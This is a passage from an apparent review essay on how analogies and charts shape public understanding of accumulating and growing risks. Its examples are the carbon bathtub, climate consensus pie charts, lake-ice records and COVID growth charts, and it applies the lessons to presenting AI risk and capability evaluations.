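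The mattress and the balloon have much the same parts, so listing what each part corresponds to would not have predicted this. One difference is that people given the mattress solved a problem that never mentioned carbon dioxide, while those who imagined the balloon had to apply it to the atmosphere. The mattress result therefore shows that people can reason about accumulation when they can easily picture it, but not whether they would apply the lesson to the climate. *Misperceptions of Global Climate Change* (2004), a working paper from the same project, drew a similar conclusion from a test on 251 students. They did better on an equivalent system that was easier to visualise, but two kinds of explanation meant to improve their mental models of the atmosphere had no significant effect.

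That doesn't explain why the balloon was worse than no analogy. Perhaps people misunderstand balloons, as Gentner's students misunderstood water pipes. A balloon stretches as it fills and pushes air out. Most people have stopped a bath from overflowing but have never tried to keep a balloon with two holes at a constant size.

*Managing our Debt*, by Newell, Kary and colleagues, reframed the accumulation problem in terms of debt and found that 44% fewer answers relied on the correlation heuristic. Debt may help because many people have managed one and already know that it keeps growing as long as they borrow more than they repay, even if they borrow the same amount each month.

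People can also learn the common principle by comparing two examples. Gonzalez and Wong had 63 people compare a bank account with a water tank before attempting the department-store problem. When both examples rose and fell in the same way as the number of shoppers, 66% of people correctly identified when the store was fullest, compared with about 42% when the examples followed a different pattern. The gap is only suggestive with so few people, but it fits the older finding that people transfer a solution more readily once something draws their attention to the relations involved.

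### Learning from a simulation or from other people

People may need more practice to abandon a wrong idea than the few minutes it takes to read about a bathtub. *World Climate*, a role-playing exercise, gives them up to three hours. Participants represent countries or groups of countries at United Nations climate talks and negotiate cuts in emissions, and a computer model then calculates the consequences. In many sessions the first agreement lets emissions peak between 2030 and 2040 and then fall slightly. Participants often expect carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to fall as well, but in the model it keeps rising. When they ask why, the person running the session often explains accumulation with the bathtub. By then, unlike readers of a leaflet, they have made a prediction and seen it fail.

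Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions attended by 2,042 people. The share who answered correctly about accumulation rose, but only from 33% to 50%. Only 42% of participants returned usable surveys both times, and the study had no comparison group. Self-selection is less of a concern because people who had to attend as part of an unrelated course showed similar gains.

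In *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, Kumar and Dutt (2018) used a simpler simulation and found larger gains. Students at an Indian technical institute controlled the level in a tank by repeatedly setting its inflow and outflow, then drew graphs for a similar problem on paper. The control group played Tetris before drawing the graphs. In one part of the experiment, students practised on problems about blood glucose and room temperature that never mentioned the climate. Afterwards, 24% drew climate graphs whose flows would not produce the required level, compared with 88% of the Tetris players.

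This is good evidence that people can apply a principle they learned in one subject to another. But all the students came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics, each group had 25 students, and they took the test immediately after practising. They also drew the absorption curve themselves, so a student could have balanced the flows by raising absorption to meet emissions, without recognising that emissions must fall.

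Talking to other people also helps. Xie and colleagues' participants chose among the four graphs, then spent ten minutes either reflecting alone or discussing the problem in an online chatroom, in pairs or groups of four. In the groups of four, 41% of people first chose the correct graph, and 75% of the groups agreed on it after discussion. Only 61% of those people said they would have chosen it themselves, so some had gone along with the correct answer without adopting it. People working alone did not improve. The researchers had asked them to question their assumptions, but 80% typed nothing in the ten minutes.

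These success rates are not directly comparable with the 17% and 11% for the bathtub, because someone guessing among four graphs has a one-in-four chance of being right, while Guy and colleagues' participants had to find a particular number on a scale. Still, the improvements from practice and discussion are larger than any improvement from the bathtub analogy alone.

### What the bathtub leaves out

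The exact answer to the bathtub problem, 3.1 gigatons a year, depends on absorption staying constant. In reality absorption changes with the amount of carbon in the air and with the state of the oceans and the land. A simulation by Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017), in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, includes a simple form of this dependence. If C is the carbon in the air, E is yearly emissions and k is the fraction that nature removes each year, then

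yearly change in C = E − kC.

Under this rule, steady emissions do eventually produce a steady level, because the outflow grows with the stock until it equals the inflow. With Guy and colleagues' figures, the outflow kC is 3.1 today and would have to reach 7.8, so carbon in the air would keep rising to about two and a half times its present amount. People who expect steady emissions to stabilise the level would be right eventually, but badly wrong about when that would happen and how high the level would be.

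This formula leaves out that oceans and plants gradually come into balance with the air and absorb less once the carbon dioxide level stops rising. To keep the level steady, emissions would then have to keep falling, eventually to around zero after subtracting whatever people remove. Someone can therefore answer the test question correctly and still wrongly conclude from the bathtub that the world can emit 3.1 gigatons a year forever. The bathtub does correctly show the more basic point that holding emissions at today's level would not stop carbon dioxide from rising.

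The story of toxic water about to overflow may also lead people to think that nothing bad happens until the water reaches the rim, whereas damage from warming increases along the way. One person controls a bath's single tap, but many countries control emissions, and cutting them has costs, which is why the role-play adds negotiations.

Sewell and colleagues ran a simulation in which participants set yearly growth targets and tried to double the size of an economy. Growth produced emissions, emissions produced warming after a delay, and warming damaged growth. A player who expanded too quickly could do well at first but later find that no target would make the economy grow. Participants who had learned at the start how these things affect one another came closer to the best strategy and avoided dangerous warming, and their advantage lasted for more than two hundred decisions. Their only goal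 was economic, so understanding the climate helped them even if they didn't care about it.

### Why support can rise without understanding

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that many people oppose strong climate policies because they misunderstand accumulation. This is plausible, since someone who thinks the carbon dioxide level will respond at once to a small cut in emissions has little reason to hurry. But Guy and colleagues could test the idea only weakly. Few of their participants found the right answer, so their studies provide little evidence about what people want once they understand the problem.

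Xie and colleagues had many more correct answers to analyze. Support for acting now rose from 69% to 81% over the session, and it also rose among people who had only reflected alone. Choosing the right graph did not significantly predict support for acting now, although the result was close to the significance threshold. The test was also limited because everyone already wanted at least low-cost measures before the task. Support might have risen because participants read about the problem or because they spent an hour thinking about it.

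In *World Climate*, Rooney-Varga and colleagues found that people who came away feeling more urgency or more hope also became more willing to act, which included discussing climate change and taking political action. Learning more was not linked to greater willingness to act once the researchers accounted for those feelings. Greater urgency was linked to learning about the effects of climate change, but not to learning how carbon accumulates, so facts about the effects may influence action indirectly.

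Support can therefore rise for reasons other than better understanding. In the bathtub study, the cause may have been the poisonous water, or the carbon passage's statement that the concentration was higher than at any time in 400,000 years. Either could worry a reader who didn't understand the drain's role. A drawing of AI risk could likewise win support for a new law without improving understanding, and a survey with questions only about the law would not show this.

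The reverse can also happen, since a person may learn that emissions must fall by 60% just to stop the rise and conclude that the task is hopeless or too expensive. Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Climate Change*, surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for climate policies depends partly on whether people think the policies would reduce emissions and how they think poorer households would fare. The bathtub metaphor doesn't help people judge whether a carbon tax would work or who would pay for it.

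## Climate facts as a pie chart and as a frozen lake

Communicators can also change only how they display a fact, without using an analogy, and two sets of climate experiments tested this. In one, Americans saw a sentence, a pie chart or a comparison with doctors showing how many climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. In the other, people saw a town's warming winters as either a graph of temperatures or a record of the years when its lake froze. The sentence and the pie chart corrected a mistake about scientists' opinions but barely changed support for action. The lake record made climate change seem more serious than the temperature graph did, perhaps partly because it made a gradual change look sudden.

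### Telling people that scientists agree

About 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change, but few Americans know it. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which only 12% put the figure at 90% or higher.

The same team had published an experiment in 2014 on how best to tell people. Its 1,104 participants thought they were answering a general opinion poll. At the start and end, they estimated what share of climate scientists had reached this conclusion. In between, one group read a sentence giving the 97% figure and another saw it as a pie chart. Eight more groups read the sentence with a metaphor, such as a question about whether they would believe 97% of doctors who concluded that their child was sick. A control group read entertainment news.

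The plain sentence raised estimates by 17.88 percentage points and the pie chart by 14.38, according to Mother Jones' *How to Convince a Republican* (2014). The metaphors all raised estimates by less. With only about a hundred people in each group, the gap between the sentence and the pie chart could easily be due to chance. The researchers later treated the two formats as equally good in *The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019).

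Among Republicans, the pie chart did best. The Real Good Center at the University of Florida quotes the researchers, who said the advantage of the text and the pie chart over the metaphors was "particularly strong for Republicans." Nobody has explained why a pie chart would work better for one party, and each group contained too few Republicans for the ranking to be reliable.

The experiment was also a hard test for the metaphors. The doctor comparison is an argument for trusting experts, but at the end participants only had to give a percentage, which everyone outside the control group had just seen. A metaphor's extra words could distract people from the number and were unlikely to help them remember it. The result is a good reason to state a number plainly, but it doesn't show that metaphors are worse at persuading people to trust scientists.

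### From perceived agreement to support for action

Van der Linden and colleagues think the number matters because, in their "gateway belief" model, people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and worry about it more. These changes then increase their support for action. The idea is plausible, since people who cannot check the science have good reason to rely on experts who agree. The political strategist Frank Luntz acted on the same idea in 2002, when he advised opponents of climate policy to keep emphasising scientific uncertainty. He argued that voters' views would change if they thought the science was settled.

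The 2015 paper estimated each link in this chain from the 2014 data, with every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points more than the control material did. Each extra point of perceived consensus went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. The two beliefs were also linked to worry, and all three were linked to support for action. Multiplying the numbers along each path and adding up the paths gives the predicted change in support:

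12.8 × [0.12 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.08 + (0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13) × 0.19] ≈ 0.5

The first two products are the paths through the two beliefs, and the rest are the paths through worry. So even if every link is causal, the model predicts that a message correcting people's estimates by almost 13 points will raise their support for action by about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a Yale researcher who had long doubted consensus messages, argued in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) that the data did not show even this. The original researchers had randomly assigned the messages, so the effect on perceived consensus was solid. But they had estimated the later links by pooling everyone, including the control group, so those links could be mere correlations. When Kahan compared the groups directly, he found that support for action had risen 2.1 points more among people who saw a message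 than in the control group, a difference that chance would produce about one time in nine. The difference in belief that climate change is happening was no clearer. Worry and belief in a human cause rose slightly more among people who saw a message, and those differences were statistically significant.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied the same year in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, arguing that a chain of causes can be real even when its total effect is too small to detect. They also pointed out that the experiment had only 115 people in the control group, compared with 989 in the message groups. Their replication, with 6,301 Americans split evenly, found significant effects on every measure, including support for action.

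Kahan considered such large samples a way to make trivial effects look important. Measuring a small effect does require a large sample, but he is right that this effect is small. On a seven-point scale, support rose by 0.08 points more in the message group than in the control group, equivalent to eight more people in every hundred moving up one point. The question was also only whether people should be doing more or less about climate change, and it is easier to agree that they should do more than to support a particular tax or ban.

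*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), an experiment with 10,527 participants, found the same pattern, with smaller effects. The table compares its results for the 97% message with those of the American replication, in standard deviations.

| Effect of the 97% message on | United States | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 |
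| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

One likely reason for the smaller effects is that people in the 27-country test already knew more. Before the message, they estimated the consensus at 85% on average, compared with 67% in the American replication. They were recruited from social media, and two thirds had a university degree. The estimate of 0.02 for support is compatible with both no effect and one almost as large as the American result. Earlier meta-analyses that the paper cites show a similar drop, from 0.56 for perceived consensus to about 0.1 for beliefs and worry. One found that climate messages in general had no effect on support for public action.

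In the 27-country test, right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they had started further from the truth. Kahan had expected consensus messages to backfire among conservatives. But the benefits may fade. In an experiment Kahan describes, a consensus message made people more convinced that humans cause climate change, and the effect had disappeared six months later.

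Some reported differences between countries deserve less weight. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that, in the 63-country study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But that study had fewer than ninety people per message in the average country, so some large differences in both directions would appear by chance. The 27-country test found evidence that the effect on support does not vary between countries.

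A consensus message may have more effect when combined with other material. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) tested ten messages on more than 13,000 Americans, and six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the study, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates meant to undermine it. None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes.

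Telling people about the consensus therefore makes them more accurate about what scientists think, but a single message will probably do very little to increase support for a policy.

### Charts of expert opinion on AI risk

A pie chart suits climate scientists' agreement because the question has two answers and nearly all the scientists give the same one. Experts on AI risk disagree widely, and many express their views as probabilities. Someone has to choose a cut-off before putting those probabilities in a pie chart.

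Suppose ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 25% and 60%. A chart of those who see at least a 1% chance would show 80% of the experts. Raising the cut-off to 5% would lower that share to 60%, and raising it to 10% would lower it to 30%. All three charts are accurate, but a person who sees only one could conclude that most experts are alarmed or that most are not, depending on the cut-off. Plotting each answer as a dot along a line would show how far apart the experts are without any cut-off, although people would probably find the dots harder to remember than a single percentage.

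The result also depends on which experts are counted. One well-known source for the climate figure is a review of scientific papers, and Mother Jones notes that its 97% refers only to papers that took a position. Leaving out the undecided could change the picture far more on a subject where many experts are unsure.

If the gateway account is right, consensus messages work because people take agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are correct, and that sign is missing when experts disagree. A second message in the 27-country test added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This did not increase worry, support for action or the belief that there is a crisis. The researchers suggest that 88% may not have been high enough to convince people, or that there was little to correct because people's average guess was already 84%. Van der Linden and colleagues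 cite research in which even a little apparent disagreement among scientists reduced support for environmental policy.

An honest chart of expert opinion on AI might therefore make people less supportive of precautions without misleading them. It would mislead them if they concluded that the danger must be small because experts disagree. In the invented example, the median estimate is 5%, which is high for a catastrophe. Researchers testing such a chart should ask people what a typical expert thinks and how much experts differ, as well as how worried they themselves are.

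### Warmer winters as temperatures or as ice

The idea for the second set of experiments came from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, interviewed long-term residents who remembered skating on the lake. She told Grist that they had noticed it froze less often but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change. Local winters had warmed by about 4 degrees Fahrenheit since 1970.

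Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether people notice climate change more readily in records of lake ice than in temperatures. They ran experiments with 799 people and follow-ups with 398 more. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* describes the procedure. Participants read about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Some then saw a graph of its average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw whether the lake had frozen each winter, which is binary data because it has only two possible values. Everyone rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. A second experiment used real records from five lakes at risk of losing their ice, and a third asked whether people saw a point where the pattern clearly changed.

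| | Saw temperatures | Saw lake ice |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of impact, fictional town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Average rating of impact, real lakes | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Saw a point of clear change | 56% | 73% |

In the lake experiments, the overall effect on perceived impact was 0.40 standard deviations. People were rating the data they had just seen, so this effect is more comparable to the effect of consensus messages on perceived consensus than to their effect on worry, which was several times smaller. The experiments did not show whether people also became more worried about climate change in general or more willing to support a policy.

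*Informing the Boiling Frog* reports that people who saw the lake record also thought the temperature had risen more, even though only the other group had seen temperatures. They agreed more closely on the year of the biggest change, too. Liu and colleagues call this impression of a sudden shift an illusion, because the underlying trend was gradual.

A simple model shows how it could arise. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter is colder than some threshold, and winters warm at a steady rate on average but vary from year to year. The table shows such a lake after equal steps of warming, measured in standard deviations of winter temperature around its average.

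| Average winter compared with the threshold | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|
| 1.5 below | 93% |
| 0.75 below | 77% |
| At the threshold | 50% |
| 0.75 above | 23% |
| 1.5 above | 7% |

The chance that the lake freezes falls gradually from year to year. But a chart of the results would show an almost unbroken run of frozen winters, then a mixed period, then an almost unbroken run without ice. A reader could easily see two different climates with a break between them.

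### Whether an illusion can inform

Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that they were "not hoodwinking people," because both charts showed the same trend. The team had created the fictional town's ice and temperature records to be equally strongly correlated with the year, which answers the objection that they had picked more alarming data for one group.

Two records with equal correlations can still differ. Turning temperatures into yes-or-no answers discards information, and if the threshold is near the average, it typically weakens the correlation with time by about a fifth. A lake record with an equally strong correlation would therefore normally come from a place that warmed somewhat more relative to the ordinary variation between winters. People who inferred more warming from the ice may have been partly right, but this can't fully explain the gap in ratings, which was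 at least as large for the real lakes.

The two charts also show different things. Everyone had read about the skating, but only the people who saw the lake record could see that it was ending, which is a good reason to rate climate change's effect on the town higher. The researchers acknowledge that emotional connection and easier reading might also play a part. Difficulty seeing the slope in the temperature graph is probably not the main reason, because the lake record still had a stronger effect when that graph included a trend line.

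The illusion, as the experiment measured it, seems too weak to explain most of the gap in ratings between the groups. The share of people who saw a clear change differed by 17 percentage points. For that alone to produce the 0.9-point gap, seeing a change would have to raise a person's rating by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The lake record may also have made the change look larger, which a yes-or-no question would not detect. In both groups, people who saw a clear change gave higher ratings, but people already impressed by the warming may have been more willing to report one.

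The lake record helps people see how often the lake freezes now compared with the past, which the temperature graph does not show, but it also makes them more likely to believe, wrongly, that the pattern changed abruptly around a particular year. Someone who believes that might look for a single cause or suppose that the worst is over.

*How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, an essay by Dubey, recommends charts that make climate change feel "less like a slow drift and more like a rupture." The fact that both charts contain the same trend doesn't justify this advice, because the trend in Townsville was a slow drift. Losing the ice is a real rupture for a skater, and a chart can show that loss honestly if its caption says the warming behind it was gradual. Jennifer Marlon, a climate communication researcher at Yale, told Grist that binary charts can convey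 urgency but usually lose some of the complexity of the data.

### AI capabilities marked as passed or failed

Tests of AI often turn gradual improvement into a yes-or-no result in the same way. Suppose an AI system has to complete ten steps in a row to break into a computer network, and a single failure ends the attempt. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that the testers record a pass when the system succeeds in more than half of its attempts.

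| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all ten | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Failed |
| 90% | 35% | Failed |
| 95% | 60% | Passed |
| 99% | 90% | Passed |

Between the second and third rows, the success rate on each step rose by only five points, half as much as between the first and second. But a chart of the recorded results would appear to show a sudden new ability between the second and third rows.

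As with the ice, crossing the threshold can matter in its own right. The people defending the network need to know whether the system can get in, and they can't learn that from its average performance on single steps. But unlike the freezing point of a lake, this threshold is set by testers, who decide how many attempts to allow and how many successes count as a pass. If the pass mark had been one success in three, the apparent breakthrough would have moved to the second row.

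A binary chart can also make people too calm. In the first two rows, the system seems to make no progress because it fails both times, but its chance of success more than triples. A lake chart can hide warming in the same way. A much colder town could warm as much as Townsville while its lake still froze every winter. The experiments used lakes that were losing their ice, so they show how such charts raise concern once the threshold is near, but they didn't test how the charts affect people before then.

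A chart of AI progress could show the success rate over time with a line at the pass mark, so people can see both the gradual improvement and the point where it starts to matter. Researchers would need to test whether people notice both, because adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not make it as striking as the ice data.

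## Epidemics drawn as curves and as crowds

Early in an epidemic, the number of cases rises faster every day, whereas Townsville's winters warmed at a steady rate. As more people become infected, they pass the disease to more others, so the total keeps doubling in about the same length of time. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, write that every infectious disease can grow this way among people who are susceptible to it, and that people consistently underestimate the result.

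Suppose a city has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. A month contains ten doublings, so on day 30 the city will have 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 cases. In general, if N₀ is the starting number and d is the doubling time in days, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

A person who assumes linear growth and sees 100 new cases in the first three days expects another 100 every three days.

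| Day | Cases, doubling every three days | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

By day 30, the guess is too low by a factor of 93. Waiting for more data helps only partly. Someone who starts on day 15 has just seen cases rise from 1,600 to 3,200 in three days. If they expect 1,600 more every three days, they will predict 11,200 cases for day 30, about a ninth of the true number.

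Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a research review, traces work on it to the 1970s and notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the mistake.

### Correcting the straight-line guess

In late March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments on Americans, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020). Each had more than 500 participants, according to a press summary that Therapy Toronto reposted. In the first, people guessed the total number of US COVID-19 cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

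The second experiment tested whether the mistake could be corrected. Before guessing, a randomly chosen group read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume cases rise at a constant pace and that American cases were doubling every three days. This group guessed closer to the true curve and supported social distancing more than the control group did. Chance alone would produce a difference in support that large about one time in fifty. But the control group hadn't read that cases were doubling every three days, and that alarming news may itself have increased support.

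In the third experiment, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. The control group made this forecast directly. The other group first guessed the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, and its final forecasts were 173% higher on average. This group also supported distancing and a lockdown more, a difference that chance would produce about one time in forty. Because both groups had the same facts, this is better evidence that working through the growth changed people's views. The article does not report how large the gains in support were.

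Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third experiment with German students and analysed answers from 124 of them. The students learned that American cases had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days and estimated the number 15 days later. If the doubling had continued, the answer would have been 1.6 million. Students given a hint to double the number every three days and space to write down the steps gave estimates 142% higher than the others. They also approved more of limits on social contact, but their approval of closing restaurants, requiring masks and moving some teaching online did not differ significantly. A significant difference on one of four policies is weak confirmation, though an experiment with so few students could have missed small effects.

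Jäckle and Ettensperger re-examined the American data and found very high guesses even for the first step. They suspected that 10–15% of participants had answered carelessly. Careless answers don't cancel out, because a guess can be millions too high but can't fall below zero. The 173% figure may therefore be less exact than it looks, but the German result suggests the improvement was real.

Rewording a question about exponential growth can improve people's answers as much as a lesson can. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 Swiss students about a country with 974 cases, where the correct forecast for 30 days later was about a million. Students told that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median forecast of 15,000. Those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, gave a median of 256,000. When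 students were instead asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was the correct 30 days with either wording.

The students also estimated the effect of handwashing and distancing if these measures lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight. The measures would prevent about 985,000 cases in the first month, or delay the millionth case by about 50 days. When growth was described with doubling times, 87% of students underestimated the number of cases prevented, but only 36% underestimated the delay. Part of this gap arises because a three-day error in timing corresponds to a factor of two in the number of cases. Still, people are more likely to form a correct belief if a health ministry says a measure will delay cases by seven weeks than if it gives a growth rate. The experiment measured how well students understood the measures' effects, but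 not whether they supported the measures.

### The same deaths on two scales

Most people followed the epidemic on charts, which newspapers drew in two ways. On a linear scale, each step up the vertical axis adds the same amount, as in 0, 20,000 and 40,000. On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies by the same factor, as in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The 3,200 cases on day 15 of the invented outbreak would be only 3% of the way up a linear chart that ends at 102,400, but halfway up a logarithmic one that runs from 100 to 102,400. Steady doubling therefore appears as a steepening curve on the linear chart and as a straight line on the logarithmic one. The logarithmic line starts to flatten as soon as the growth rate falls, even if the daily number of new cases is still rising.

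In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 Americans the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020 on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. To test understanding, they asked in which of two recent weeks deaths had increased more, then asked a similar question about an invented disease. Participants also forecast the total for 25 April, and the researchers counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a standard statistical model. The shares given below for the invented disease and for accurate forecasts were calculated from the published regressions.

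| | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about COVID-19 deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate forecast | 41% | 30% |
| Average forecast (actual total 54,256) | 63,429 | 71,250 |

The people with the logarithmic chart picked the right one of the two weeks less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, so many of them must have drawn a definite but false conclusion. They probably saw the line flatten and inferred that fewer people had died in the later week. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) report in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, a summary for the London School of Economics, that these people were about as confident in their answers as the people with the linear chart.

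The evidence that the scale changed people's policy views is much weaker. Romano and colleagues report that people who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis, supported closing non-essential businesses less, wanted any closure to last longer and would wear masks less often. But comparing the two groups directly shows no clear difference in any of the policy answers, and chance alone would produce a difference in worry that large about one time in twelve. The policy effects appear only after adjusting statistically for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart.

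That adjustment is a problem because the chart's scale affected whether people understood it. The adjustment compares the minority who could read the logarithmic chart with the large majority who could read the linear one, and the first group probably already knew more mathematics. The adjusted differences may come from who was in each group rather than from the scale.

A Canadian experiment found that charts of COVID-19 cases had no effect on policy views. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. One group saw the country's cases on a linear scale, another on a logarithmic scale, and a third saw no chart. All three supported the instruction to stay at home about equally and had similar expectations of when people would return to work. The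 researchers suggest that Canadians had already made up their minds or had already seen many such charts. Support also had little room to rise, since 54% of people gave the instruction the highest possible score.

*Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments* (Ryan and Evers, 2021) did find an effect. In one study, 265 Americans looked at charts of cases in four countries and rated each country on seven-point scales. Those who saw linear charts gave higher average ratings than those who saw logarithmic charts for the speed of growth (5.30 against 4.48), the danger (5.85 against 5.67) and the need for strong policies (5.42 against 5.16). A larger study of 891 people found the same pattern. Both analyses treated each person's four ratings as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty of the results, but the differences in the larger study are clear enough to survive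 a correction.

The two teams asked different questions, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ryan and Evers had people judge countries, most of them foreign, from charts. Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about an order they were already living under. A chart influences people's judgments about its own contents, such as the ratings of Townsville, more than it influences opinions they have held for weeks.

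### Why forecasts improve on one scale and then on the other

Romano and colleagues' participants made better forecasts with the linear scale, but *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite. Its 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. They underestimated the growth more on linear charts than on logarithmic ones, and did worst when the linear axis was extended to 10,000, as it might be to fit a country with a larger outbreak. The height of the axis made no difference on logarithmic charts.

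In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) proposed that linear and logarithmic scales suit different tasks. They showed 95 Lithuanian students charts of fictional outbreaks in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. With the linear chart, 95% correctly identified when Spain's daily cases had increased more, compared with 42% with the logarithmic chart. Many who saw the logarithmic chart also read a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. But with the logarithmic chart, 96% correctly predicted whether Czech cases would go on to grow like Spain's or like Finland's, compared with 60% with the linear chart.

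This explains why people read linear charts better, but it doesn't fully explain the forecasting results, because Romano and colleagues also asked for a forecast, and people who saw the linear scale were more accurate. The state of the epidemic probably matters too. The outbreaks in Hutzler and colleagues' study grew by more than 30% a day on average, so extending the logarithmic line straight ahead gave a nearly correct forecast. By mid-April 2020, American deaths were growing far more slowly. Romano and colleagues' benchmark statistical model in effect extended the recent daily toll in a straight line, and it came within 3% of the actual total.

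If people tend to extend whatever line they see on a chart, they will forecast best on the scale where future data will form a straight line. Nobody can be sure in advance which scale that is, whether the chart shows an epidemic or the length of the tasks that AI models complete.

People who learn about doubling can make the opposite mistake and overestimate growth. American deaths rose from 39,014 on 18 April to 54,256 a week later. Had they doubled every three days, as cases did in March, they would have reached about 197,000. The exercise that Lammers and colleagues designed taught people to calculate the result of repeated doubling, but not to ask how long the doubling would last.

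Teaching people to read a logarithmic scale helps some more than others. After two slides on logarithmic axes, the computer science students in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' study improved from 35% to 89% at reading off a value, while the language students improved only from 50% to 58%. In another of Ryan and Evers' studies, a video of under two minutes narrowed the gap between the two scales in judged growth and danger but did not close it. Romano and colleagues recommend linear charts for the general public, or at least both scales together, and the evidence supports this recommendation for describing what has already happened.

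### Showing how vaccination protects other people

A chart of total cases doesn't show how one person's choice affects anyone else. Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, an effect called herd immunity, because a disease dies out if each infected person passes it to fewer than one other on average. Suppose each case would lead to four more if nobody were immune, the vaccine protects completely, and people mix at random. Then vaccinating more than three quarters of the population brings that average below one.

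| Share vaccinated | New cases caused by each case | Cases in the fifth round of infection, starting from one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1,024 |
| 50% | 2 | 32 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.01 |

If each case would lead to R others without vaccination, the outbreak shrinks once the vaccinated share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 75% when R is 4. *Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild*, a randomised trial, cites estimates that stopping COVID-19 would require vaccinating 60–90% of the population, depending on factors such as how well the vaccine works.

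A simulation can show an infection spreading or dying out in a crowd, depending on how many people are vaccinated. Cornelia Betsch, Robert Böhm and colleagues tested explanations of herd immunity on 2,107 adults in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, India, Hong Kong, Vietnam and South Korea. *Social nudges for vaccination*, which set out to repeat the experiment in Britain, reports that the explanations in the original study made people more willing to get vaccinated. Drawing on several studies, the paper concludes that telling people that vaccination protects others and demonstrating the effect visually seem to help most.

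Greater willingness to be vaccinated doesn't prove that people understood the process. An explanation of herd immunity is also a moral appeal, since it mentions people who cannot be vaccinated, such as those with serious allergies, and a person could respond to that appeal without understanding the threshold. Understanding the threshold might make someone less willing, because once enough neighbours are vaccinated, the disease will die out whether or not one more person is.

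*Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text*, a German study, compared two ways of informing adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants were not asked why they had or hadn't changed their minds, so the study cannot show whether better understanding was the reason. Asking them what would happen at different vaccination levels would help to separate understanding from goodwill.

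### Risks as rows of figures

Doctors explain risks to patients with a simpler picture of a crowd, called an icon array. It is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with some coloured to show how many people will be affected. Its main advantage is that it also shows the people who escape harm.
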